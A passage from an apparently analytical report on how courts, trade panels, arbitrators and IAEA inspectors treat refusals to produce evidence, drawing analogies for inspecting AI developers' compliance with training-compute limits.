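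Much of the withheld material became public later, largely through the criminal tribunal's trial of Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav general staff. In the minutes, Yugoslavia's leaders discuss how to support the Bosnian Serb army, including through special personnel centres that kept its officers on Belgrade's payroll. The minutes are strong evidence of support, but no order to carry out the Srebrenica massacre has been found in them. Even judges who could read them disagreed about how the law should treat such support. The tribunal convicted Perišić in 2011 of aiding and abetting crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica, then acquitted him on appeal in 2013.

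So it would have been sound to infer that Belgrade was more deeply involved than it admitted, but the published minutes don't support the much larger inference that it had directed the massacre. Wigmore's "indefinitely though strongly" was difficult to apply because Serbia's secrecy suggested that the passages were damaging, but not which of Bosnia's allegations they would have supported. The judges might have learned more from a request for the minutes of particular meetings in the summer of 1995 than from one for the whole series.

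### A duty to cooperate, and records that ought to exist

Croatia brought a similar case against Serbia and lost it in 2015. Croatia accepted that it had to prove its allegations, but argued that Serbia was best placed to explain what had happened in areas under Serbian control. The Court agreed that a respondent should cooperate by supplying any evidence it has that could help resolve the dispute. But it refused to reverse the burden of proof, because Serbia didn't have to prove that genocidal acts had not taken place. A state with a duty to supply evidence can therefore supply very little and still win, unless the judges are willing to draw an adverse inference from what it withholds.

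The Court has been stricter about records that a government would be expected to have if it had obeyed the law. In 2010, it decided Guinea's case against the Democratic Republic of the Congo over the arrest and expulsion of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman. Guinea said that the authorities had never told Diallo why they were arresting him. It is hard to prove that something was not said, but the Court reasoned that a public authority can generally show that it followed a required procedure by producing the paperwork. The Congo produced no document showing that it had told Diallo the reasons when it arrested him in November 1995, and the Court found that it had not told him. The Court warned that a missing record won't justify this conclusion in every case, since the procedure may have taken place long ago or may not have been one that leaves a written record.

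The Diallo reasoning would suit some AI disputes better than Corfu Channel does. Suppose a treaty requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and a developer can't produce a single test result. A developer that ran the tests would almost certainly have results to show, so their absence is good evidence that it didn't run them. The reasoning doesn't fit the undeclared training run, because a developer that never carried out the run has no document that proves this and can only account for its chips in other ways.

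### Myanmar

On 19 November 2026, the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. According to *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), a same-day EJIL: Talk! analysis by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, the Court had never before found that a state had committed genocide. Because Myanmar had refused to let the UN's fact-finding mission in, The Gambia, which brought the case, had to rely largely on evidence from outside the country.

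Before the judgment, The Gambia appeared to be at a serious disadvantage. In the Bosnian case, the judges could rely on a criminal tribunal's convictions for Srebrenica. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) pointed out that no such convictions existed for Myanmar, and that the Court's rules of proof tend to make findings of genocide rare. Under one of these rules, a state's intent to destroy a group can be inferred from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* reports that, at a hearing on 27 January 2026, The Gambia's lawyers also accused the junta of spoliation, alleging that it had deliberately destroyed evidence to hide the true scale of the killings. They called the UN mission's figure of 10,000 deaths a conservative underestimate and cited projections of more than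 twice as many.

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) addresses Myanmar's non-cooperation in paragraphs 128 to 131. They are in the part on weighing the evidence, next to the paragraphs on witnesses and UN reports, and not with those on the burden and standard of proof. Neither Milanovic's analysis, published the same day, nor the UN investigators' summary of the judgment mentions an adverse inference, so the case is not a safe precedent for drawing one.

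The commentators do describe a Court that accepted evidence gathered without Myanmar's help. In a second post, EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), Milanovic explains how the judges treated two UN bodies. The fact-finding mission had asked only whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" an allegation, a much lower standard than the Court's, so the judges used its findings with some caution. But they considered its methods rigorous, and on the whole found it even more credible than similar sources in earlier cases. The later Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) had collected its evidence to the standard of a criminal trial, and the judges gave its reports considerable weight. The formal standard of proof remained "fully conclusive" evidence, which Milanovic regards as practically the same as proof beyond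 reasonable doubt.

This approach reduces what a state gains by keeping inspectors out, without requiring a guess about what they would have found. It works only if there is good evidence outside. Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, where investigators could interview them. An AI training run has far fewer witnesses, nearly all of them employees of the developer, and outsiders can observe little besides the data centre's electricity use and heat. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to collect outside evidence routinely, before anyone refused it access.

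Some of the Court's other findings suggest that it didn't assume the worst about the missing evidence. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, the Court held that the evidence supported the estimate of 10,000 deaths. It also found that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged, and by 14 votes to one it rejected the claim that Myanmar had publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. If the judges had held every gap in the evidence against Myanmar, The Gambia would probably have won on those two claims as well.

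**The Court treated the destruction of evidence as a separate breach.** In January 2020, early in the case, it had ordered Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence about the alleged genocide and to ensure its preservation. The order resembled a preservation notice, except that it came from a court and bound a state. In 2026, the Court found that Myanmar had violated the order, according to the IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*. The judges addressed this violation in paragraphs 627 to 645 of the judgment, long after they had reached their conclusion on genocide in paragraph 469. They could therefore hold Myanmar responsible for the loss without deciding what the lost evidence would have shown.

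The order also came more than two years after the killings of 2017, so it couldn't protect evidence that had already disappeared. An AI treaty that relied on such orders would have a worse version of this weakness, because a developer can delete six weeks of checkpoints in an afternoon.

The burning and razing of Rohingya villages removed physical traces of what had happened there. The International Court of Justice also discussed this destruction, together with the resettlement of other communities on the same land, as a factor in deciding whether Myanmar intended to destroy the group. Used this way, the razing is direct evidence of intent, and no one has to infer what investigators might have found in the ruins. Deleted checkpoints are seldom direct evidence of a violation, because deleting files is not part of training a model over the limit.

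As Milanovic reads their joint opinion, the six dissenting judges thought that the UN material, even if all of it were accepted as proven, didn't make genocidal intent the only reasonable inference, because an intention to drive the Rohingya out was another reasonable explanation. Missing evidence was not their main complaint. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, observes that the majority and the dissenters agreed on the test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. He argues that courts need a method for checking whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent, since a state may want both to expel a group and to destroy it.

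His two questions also apply well to refused access. When a developer says it turned inspectors away to protect its weights, a tribunal can ask whether anything supports this, such as earlier thefts or the same policy towards other visitors. It can then ask whether the explanation rules out a breach. The explanation usually won't, because a company can sincerely fear leaks and also be hiding a training run.

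Myanmar also objected more broadly that The Gambia's list of "indicators" of genocidal intent created a presumption and so reversed the burden of proof. Before the judgment, Just Security, a website on law and security, argued against this that the indicators were simply evidence, and that Myanmar had a tactical choice between answering them and running a higher risk of losing. Likewise, an adverse inference doesn't shift the burden of proof to a developer that stays silent about a refusal, but the silence leaves the judges with only the inspectors' explanation.

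### Why the results differ

In a 2012 article on the Court's treatment of circumstantial evidence and adverse inferences, Michael Scharf and Margaux Day saw an apparent conflict between Corfu Channel and the Bosnian case. One side had exclusive access to important evidence in both cases, but the Court allowed liberal inferences against Albania and declined to draw them against Serbia.

The conflict shrinks considerably if one compares only how the Court treated refusals to produce documents. Albania lost because of its telegrams, its lookouts and the shape of its coastline, not because it refused to produce a document. Britain did refuse to produce one in 1949, and the Court inferred nothing from that, just as it inferred nothing from Serbia's blacked-out minutes. Both governments cited secrecy, and innocent states also have military secrets to protect. The Court has been quite consistent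 on this point, and much more cautious than some human rights, trade and investment tribunals.

The facts explain most of the remaining difference between how the Court treated Albania and Serbia. Britain had to prove only that Albania knew about the mines, and the circumstantial evidence bore directly on that. Bosnia had to prove that Serbia controlled a particular operation or knowingly helped with it, and evidence of general support did not settle either point. The Court's own reason, that other evidence was available, explains less of the difference. Bosnia had far more documents than Britain, but not the ones that might have settled those points. The result in Bosnia's case owed as much to the Court's choice not to ask for those documents as to the availability of other evidence.

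The high standard of proof limits how much any refusal can prove. The Court has never put a number on "fully conclusive", but suppose it means 95%. The refusal of full access in the earlier example, with its ratio of 2.7, could bring a case to 95% only if the other evidence had already reached 88%. A refusal of managed access, with a ratio of 16, could do so if the other evidence had reached 54%. If the Court had asked Serbia to show the blacked-out passages to the judges alone, and it had still refused, secrecy would have been a much weaker excuse and the judges would have had far more reason to hold the refusal against Serbia.

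## When human rights, trade and arbitration tribunals draw the inference

Human rights courts, trade panels and arbitrators draw adverse inferences from a party's refusal more readily than the International Court of Justice does. Their cases do not involve AI, but they show what a tribunal requires before it draws an inference and how much it is then willing to infer.

### A disappearance in Honduras

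On 12 September 1981, heavily armed men in a car without licence plates seized a student, Manfredo Velásquez, in a car park in Tegucigalpa, Honduras. He never reappeared. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which brought the case, couldn't search Honduran barracks without the government's cooperation. It argued that a policy of disappearances is designed to destroy the evidence of each one, so if it could prove such a policy and link Velásquez to it, circumstantial evidence should be enough to prove the rest of its case.

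In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state couldn't defend itself by pointing to a gap in the evidence that nobody could fill without the state's help. The Commission still had the burden of proof, and because the charge was so serious, the evidence had to be convincing. The Court added that it could treat the state's silence, or "elusive or ambiguous answers", as an admission unless the record showed otherwise.

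The judges thought the way Honduras had defended itself would have been enough to prove many of the allegations, but they also admitted late evidence, ordered more, and based their findings largely on witnesses. Between 100 and 150 people had disappeared from 1981 to 1984. The kidnappers' cars had tinted glass, which required special official permission. The authorities had also denied holding people who later turned up in their custody, and this weakened their denials about Velásquez. If a government denies detentions whether or not it carried them out, its denials are almost no evidence either way.

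This reasoning only partly fits the undeclared training run. A disappearance involves concealment by definition, whereas AI developers keep their checkpoints secret for ordinary commercial reasons. Inspectors following the Honduran model would have to prove a practice, such as several earlier undeclared runs, and then link the six weeks in question to it.

### The Litvinenko file

Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to "furnish all necessary facilities" for examining a case. Under the European Court of Human Rights' *Carter v. Russia* (2021), this duty applies from the moment the Court makes a request. If a government withholds material without a satisfactory explanation, the judges can find a breach of Article 38 and can also infer that the applicant's allegations are well founded. Rule 44C of the Court's 2023 rules separately lets the judges draw inferences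 when a party fails to participate effectively.

*Carter* concerned Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer who died in London in 2006 after drinking tea laced with radioactive polonium-210. His widow blamed the Russian state. The Court asked Russia for its investigation file, and Russia refused because the investigation was still going on. The Court then asked only for the documents Russia itself was relying on, and Russia refused again. By then some fifteen years had passed since the killing, and Russia no longer claimed that the investigation was continuing. It had already shared many of the documents with British authorities, so they were hardly confidential.

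The judges reached their conclusion in stages, and the refusal came in late:

1. They found it proven beyond reasonable doubt that two men, Andrei Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun, had poisoned Litvinenko. Investigators had found polonium in the men's hotel rooms and in the teapot.
2. They found a strong prima facie case, meaning one that succeeds if nobody answers it, that the men were working for the Russian state. Neither had a personal motive, and the polonium must have come from a state-controlled reactor.
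3. The killing could in theory have been a "rogue operation". But only Russia had the information to show this, and it had refused to extradite the suspects, so the burden of proof shifted to Russia.
4. Russia produced nothing. The Court said that it could draw adverse inferences from this, and held Russia responsible for the killing.

So the Court used the refusal to rule out one remaining alternative in a case that was already strong. In the same judgment, it repeated that it doesn't find a state responsible for a death whose circumstances are still a matter of "speculation and assumption". The case was strong mostly because of a British public inquiry, which had heard 62 witnesses and itself declined to infer anything from the suspects' absence. Strasbourg Observers (2021) doubts that the burden would have shifted if the Court had excluded the inquiry's report.

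An AI case could easily raise the same issue. Suppose inspectors prove that the over-limit run took place in the developer's data centre, and the developer blames a customer who rented the chips. Only the developer has the rental records. Under the reasoning in *Carter*, it would have to produce them or lose on that point. If the inspectors had only the chip count and a suspicion, the burden of proof would stay with them.

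The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) is closer to a dispute about inspectors. Russia took no part in this stage of the case, and the official summary lists inferences drawn from the limited access given to independent monitors and outside observers. The judges still required proof beyond reasonable doubt. They gave significant weight to the factual findings of a UN commission that had conducted hundreds of interviews and examined graves and weapon remnants, but treated its legal conclusions with some caution. They also found a separate breach of Article 38. Ukraine didn't win every point by default, since the Court refused to rule on violations that occurred after Russia left the Convention in September 2022.

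### Canada's aircraft loans

Trade disputes are closer to AI compliance disputes than human rights cases are, because they involve less grave harm and more confidential business data. In the 1990s, Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its exports of regional jets through cheap loans from a state lender, the Export Development Corporation. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) asked Canada for the terms on which the lender had financed one sale to an American airline, but Canada refused. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from such panels, considered whether the panel should have drawn an adverse inference from this refusal.

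Canada argued that it did not have to answer until Brazil had made out a prima facie case. The Appellate Body replied that a panel may need the information to decide whether there is such a case, and that a party can't judge this for itself. Under the governing rule, members "should" respond promptly and fully to a panel's requests, but the Appellate Body read the word as imposing a duty. Without that duty, a state could take control of the fact-finding by refusing to answer.

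Canada's other excuse was that the panel's safeguards for business secrets were inadequate, but Canada had proposed them itself and the panel had made only one change. Canada asked for the same safeguards on appeal, which the Appellate Body found "curious". A developer that helps write the terms of managed access and then turns the inspectors away would be in a similar position.

The Appellate Body held that panels may draw adverse inferences even without a prima facie case, as long as the facts rationally support them. It also said that such an inference is not a punishment. Under Nance's distinction, trade panels therefore draw these inferences to find the truth.

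Canada still won the point without disclosing its loan terms. The panel had found the evidence of a subsidy too weak, partly because Brazil hadn't tried to show that the loan was cheaper than the market rate. The Appellate Body said that it "might well have" drawn the inference itself, but that the panel had made no legal error by declining to, so the claim stayed "not proven". When an inference is optional, a party that withholds evidence can reasonably hope that a cautious panel won't draw it.

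### Adverse facts available

A party that withholds records has much less to gain under American anti-dumping law. Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than their normal value, usually the price at home, and importing countries may impose a duty to offset the difference. To calculate the duty, the US Department of Commerce needs the exporter's own sales records, which it can't seize in a foreign country. The Tariff Act therefore lets the department replace missing records with "facts otherwise available", and in some cases with facts adverse to the exporter.

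Commerce must first find that necessary information is missing, or that the exporter withheld it, delivered it late, impeded the inquiry or supplied figures that officials couldn't verify. That finding alone lets Commerce use only a neutral substitute for the information. To choose an unfavourable one, Commerce must also find that the exporter failed to cooperate to the best of its ability. In *Nippon Steel* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the best of a company's ability means the maximum it can do. The standard allows for honest mistakes but doesn't excuse carelessness or poor record-keeping, and Commerce doesn't have to prove a bad motive.

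If the substitute comes from secondary information, such as the complaint that American producers filed to start the case, Commerce must corroborate it from independent sources as far as practicable. In a dispute over Thai shrimp, most exporters without a rate of their own paid a 5.95% duty. One of them, Gallant Ocean, didn't answer Commerce's questionnaire, and Commerce raised its rate to 57.64%, based on the American producers' complaint. In 2010, the appeals court set the higher rate aside because Commerce hadn't tied it to Gallant's actual business, and cooperating exporters had far lower rates.

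The same court had said in 2000 that an adverse rate should be a reasonably accurate estimate of the true one, with some increase to deter others from refusing. This standard openly combined estimation with deterrence, but kept the penalty close to the facts. Congress relaxed it in 2015, so Commerce no longer has to estimate what a company's rate would have been if it had cooperated, or show that the adverse rate reflects commercial reality.

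A WTO panel has also found a related American practice inconsistent with the international agreement on subsidies. When officials checking a company's books found government assistance that the company hadn't reported, they used adverse facts to treat the assistance as an unfair subsidy. An AI inspector could similarly find an undeclared job on a cluster and assume, without enough evidence, that it was the forbidden run.

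The American method is better at filling in a quantity than at deciding whether something happened. Suppose the developer in the example withholds its chip-usage records. The inspectors could assume that every unexplained chip-hour went into one run, which would put that run well over the limit. A corroboration rule would require them to check this assumption against independent evidence, such as electricity use. High electricity use would support the total number of chip-hours, but not the assumption that they all went into one run.

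### The arbitrators' conditions

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties choose and pay, and they can't have documents seized. Many follow the International Bar Association's rules on evidence. Under Article 9(6), quoted in Corrs' *International arbitration can adverse inference fill the gap created by missing evidence*, if a party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce a document it was ordered to produce, the tribunal may infer that the document would be adverse to that party's interests. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Australian Arbitration Week Recap* (2024), this goes further than the usual inference in Australian courts, which is only that the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the party.

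The article doesn't specify how much other evidence a tribunal needs. Jeremy Sharpe, an international lawyer, proposed conditions in a 2006 article that arbitration lawyers still use. Together with the rule about explanations, they amount to five. Applied to a developer that withholds its chip-usage logs for the six weeks, they would work roughly like this:

- **Some evidence already points to the fact.** Power readings and an engineer's account of a large run would do. The inspectors must also produce whatever else they have.
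- **The logs exist and the developer controls them.** If a cloud company keeps the logs and won't release them, the developer hasn't withheld anything.
- **The developer knew that it had to produce them.** A dated order naming the logs settles this, whereas a general appeal for openness doesn't.
- **No good reason excuses the refusal.** Trade secrets might be one, until the inspectors offer to read the logs under managed access.
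- **The inference fits the rest of the record.** If other reliable records already account for most of the chip-hours, the logs can't be hiding the run in that data centre.

The last condition also limits what the tribunal may infer. Missing chip logs might support a finding about how much compute the developer used, but they have little to do with whether it concealed safety tests.

Courts reviewing arbitrators' decisions seem comfortable with adverse inferences that only support other evidence. Mondaq's *The Principle of Adverse Inferences in International Arbitration* describes a case in which the Paris Court of Appeal accepted an inference, noting that the arbitrators had relied mainly on the evidence before them. More surprisingly, the arbitrators hadn't been obliged to ask the party why it was withholding the document. The Appellate Body gave wiser advice in *Canada – Aircraft*, which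 was that panels should warn a party during the case of what they may infer. A warning is easy to give, and a developer that still refuses can't later say it misunderstood the consequences.

It is doubtful that adverse inferences make parties hand over documents. *Some Normative Inferences about Inferences in International Arbitration* (2025) calls it unrealistic to expect them to work as a general incentive. The American duties are probably the exception, because exporters can estimate in advance what they will pay if they don't respond.

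### Parties that cannot comply

One objection is that these rules punish parties that are unable to produce records along with the guilty. A small exporter may not keep accounts in the form Commerce wants, and a government may have lost its archives in a revolution. In AI, a start-up may never have had the staff to keep orderly training logs, while a large developer with a compliance department could answer a request for them in a day.

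The European Court partly meets the objection by limiting the duty to material the government holds and by hearing explanations. In trade, the subsidies agreement has special rules for one kind of case, under which panels "should" draw adverse inferences from non-cooperation. A panel must first consider a neutral representative's advice on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the parties tried to comply. American law requires Commerce to point out deficient answers and, where practicable, allow time to correct them. An exporter that promptly reports a difficulty can propose another way of supplying the data. In arbitration, Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Inferences in Defense of Good Faith* explains that a justified refusal rules out the inference. A refusal may be justified because the request is too broad, the party doesn't control the document, or the document is legally privileged.

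These safeguards work better for documents that someone refuses to show than for documents that no longer exist. Suppose the developer overwrote its checkpoints before anyone asked for them. An arbitrator applying Sharpe's conditions would have nothing to order it to produce. Under the *Nippon Steel* standard, the developer could still lose if a responsible company would have known to keep them. For an AI developer, the American approach is fair only if a rule had told it in advance which checkpoints to save. (American courts apply a different test again to electronic records lost during a lawsuit.)

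### Conditions common to all three

Tribunals in all three fields look for much the same things before they hold a refusal against a party. Someone with authority must have asked for identifiable information, and the party must have had a duty to answer. The party must have been able to get the information, or at least should have kept it. It must have had a fair chance to explain itself and failed to give an explanation the tribunal accepts. The inference must also have some support beyond the refusal itself. The amount of support required varies. The European Court of Human Rights wanted a strong prima facie case before it shifted the burden of proof to Russia, while the Appellate Body would accept less for an inference that does not shift the burden.

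A case against an AI developer that refused access to a voluntary evaluator would fail at the first step, because the developer had no duty to give anyone access.

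## How nuclear inspectors treat refused access in Iran, Syria and North Korea

Almost every country without nuclear weapons has accepted a legal duty to admit nuclear inspectors, so it can't defend a refusal by claiming that it didn't have to give access. The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations and answers to a Board of Governors of 35 states. Their experience is probably the closest precedent for an AI inspectorate, but the Board isn't a court, and its members vote partly on political grounds.

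### Declarations and the Board's two findings

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the state says it is and in the stated amounts, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. They check correctness by weighing, sampling, sealing and filming. Completeness is much harder to check because inspectors must look for things the state says don't exist. An AI developer's list of declared training runs could likewise be correct but omit a run that exceeded the limit.

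Routine inspections take place mostly at declared facilities. A state can also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and places. If the agency considers its information inadequate, it can request a special inspection, including at places the state hasn't declared. It has requested one against a state's will only once, in North Korea.

When verification fails, the Board can make two findings. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, it can find a state in non-compliance, meaning that the state has broken its safeguards agreement. The Board is then supposed to report the state to the UN Security Council. Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, which has counterparts in other states' agreements, the Board can find that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. The Board can also report a state to the Security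 Council on this unable-to-verify finding, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

Under Article 19, a gap in the evidence hurts the state being inspected. The state needs a positive conclusion from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the gap alone is enough to deny it one, without any inference about what the state is hiding. In the Bosnian case at the International Court of Justice, by contrast, the blacked-out minutes hurt Bosnia, because it had to prove its claim.

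### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran first went through this process between 2003 and 2006. After an exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, inspectors found that Iran had enriched uranium and separated a little plutonium without telling them. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it didn't (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Because inspectors had already found the unreported work, the Board didn't have to infer the underlying breach from a refusal.

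The later dispute began in 2019, when the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared material at four places. Inspectors visited one of them, Turquzabad, that year. In January 2020, they asked to see two more, Varamin and Marivan, and Iran refused for about seven months before letting them in. According to the IAEA (2025), they found particles of processed uranium at both sites, as they had at Turquzabad. They saw no point in visiting the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had stripped and levelled it years before.

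Inspectors rarely learn what a refusal kept them from seeing, and here the result supported their suspicion. But particles alone don't show when or why somebody handled the uranium. In 2023, the agency accepted that Iran's explanation for the Marivan particles was possible and stopped asking about them. It never received an explanation it found technically credible for the particles at Varamin or Turquzabad.

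In May 2025, the agency concluded that Varamin, Turquzabad and Lavisan-Shian had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s (The Star, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). It also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it to an unknown location. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, noted that this was the first time the agency had connected the sites with one another and with missing nuclear material.

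Iran denied all of this. A year earlier, it had maintained there was never a location to declare, according to its state news agency, IRNA (2024). In its official reply to the 2025 assessment, the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, it stressed that nobody had evidence it had diverted material to military purposes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded from physical traces and other evidence that Iran had handled uranium it never declared. Iran might have since used up that uranium, mixed it with declared material or kept it hidden from inspectors. The agency said it couldn't tell which without credible answers. A tribunal that assumed the worst about missing evidence would have concluded that Iran was still hiding the uranium.

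### Cameras and continuity of knowledge

Between visits to a uranium store, inspectors rely on seals, cameras and records to show that nothing has changed since the last count. If they go without these for long enough, they lose track of the material, which the International Atomic Energy Agency calls a loss of "continuity of knowledge" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Iran reduced the IAEA's oversight in stages. In February 2021, it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. In June 2022, it removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency then lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The IAEA (2025) considers this loss of knowledge permanent.

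Inspectors who return to a uranium store can weigh the uranium again, but if a workshop has built centrifuges unobserved for a year, counting the machines at known plants won't reveal any that went elsewhere. A six-week gap in a data centre's chip-usage logs would be just as hard to fill by counting the chips afterwards.

Iran's removal of the cameras is only weak evidence of its intentions. The cameras were part of the 2015 deal, which the United States had left in 2018, and Iran took them down in retaliation for a critical Board resolution. A government with nothing to hide might have done the same. Iran had less excuse for abandoning Code 3.1, which the agency regards as a legal obligation that no state can suspend on its own.

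### The resolution of 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the Board adopted a resolution on the undeclared sites by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The text, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), has 13 operative paragraphs, and three of them contain findings:

- **Paragraph 3.** Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to give full and timely cooperation about undeclared material and activities constitute non-compliance under Article XII.C.
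- **Paragraph 4.** The agency is not able to verify that Iran has diverted no nuclear material to weapons.
- **Paragraph 5.** The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, can't give an assurance that Iran's programme is exclusively peaceful, and this raises questions for the Security Council.

Under paragraph 3, the failure to cooperate is itself the breach, regardless of what it may have concealed. Paragraph 4 means the Board could not rule out diversion. The Board did not find in either paragraph that diversion had occurred.

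The other paragraphs are mostly about what should happen next. The Board regretted Iran's lack of cooperation and backed Grossi (paragraphs 1 and 2), but put off the report to the Security Council (paragraph 6). It told Iran to explain the particles at two sites, say where the material or contaminated equipment was now, supply documents and answers, and let inspectors in to take samples (paragraph 7). It also insisted that Iran follow Code 3.1 (paragraph 8) and called on it to remedy its non-compliance urgently (paragraph 10). The agency could close the issues once it had received and verified what it asked for (paragraph 9). The Board also supported diplomacy, made the text public and kept the matter on its agenda (paragraphs 11 to 13).

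The preamble is harsher than the findings. In it, the Board noted the agency's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at three sites, which would itself be a breach, and accused Iran of "activities consistent with concealment efforts", including extensive cleaning of sites. The Board could have based paragraph 3 on these points, much as it had based its 2005 finding on unreported work. It probably chose the failure to cooperate because that was easier to prove. Iran could dispute the origin of a uranium particle, but the agency's own correspondence showed which questions Iran had left unanswered.

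A similar pair of findings would suit version one of the AI example. The inspecting body could find that the developer broke its duty to give access and, separately, that nobody can confirm whether the over-limit run took place.

### After the bombing

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025) gives this order of events.

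Iran let inspectors back into each undamaged facility at least once, as PBS reported, but into none of the bombed ones. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran formally cancelled it in November after the agency's Board passed another resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. In early June, inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant, but nowhere else.

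| Date of resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance and an inability to verify, but postponed the report to the Security Council |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Told Iran to comply fully, and asked Grossi for regular reports on its uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Regretted a year without a remedy, and repeated that the agency could not verify |
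| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The agency's main worry was uranium that Iran had declared. Before the war, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, according to Grossi's June 2026 IAEA report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, as roughly enough for one weapon. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), enough for about ten weapons. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but by June 2026 they could no longer say how much there was or where it was.

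In its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA Board recalled its 2025 finding of non-compliance and listed the lack of access to the bombed sites as part of Iran's failure to remedy it. The Board did not make a separate finding that refusing this access was non-compliance. Specialists can confuse the two disputes. The Arms Control Association, for example, dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusals after the strikes, but the Board made that finding before the strikes.

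The four Western states behind the September resolution argued in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Statute obliged the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. They said the Board had put this off at every meeting since June 2025 without getting better cooperation. The referral imposes no sanctions by itself, as bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) points out, and Russia or China could veto new ones.

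### Iran's reply, and what it explains

Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said in September 2026 that the so-called non-compliance stemmed from the attacks. PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied at the Board's November meeting that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim.

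The bombing can't have caused the conduct behind the non-compliance finding, because that conduct came first. Iran had failed to explain the particles since 2019, refused two visits in 2020, abandoned Code 3.1 in 2021 and removed the cameras in 2022. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) shows that the September referral also rests on the older dispute.

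The reply is much stronger for the bombed sites. The inspectors were first absent by the agency's own decision. Since then, Iran would have had good reason to keep quiet about its surviving uranium even if it had diverted nothing. In November 2025, the Board, which includes the United States, asked Grossi to report where the uranium was. A year later, Iran complained of the US president's public threats to strike its nuclear facilities and of an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran Daily, a government newspaper, also carried the legal argument that the safeguards agreement contains no specific provision for wartime. The agency insists that Iran can't suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

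A refusal isn't stronger evidence of diversion just because it breaks a legal duty to admit inspectors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of governments that had diverted uranium would refuse access when under threat, and that 80% of those that hadn't would also refuse. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, so a refusal would raise a 20% probability of diversion to only 23%.

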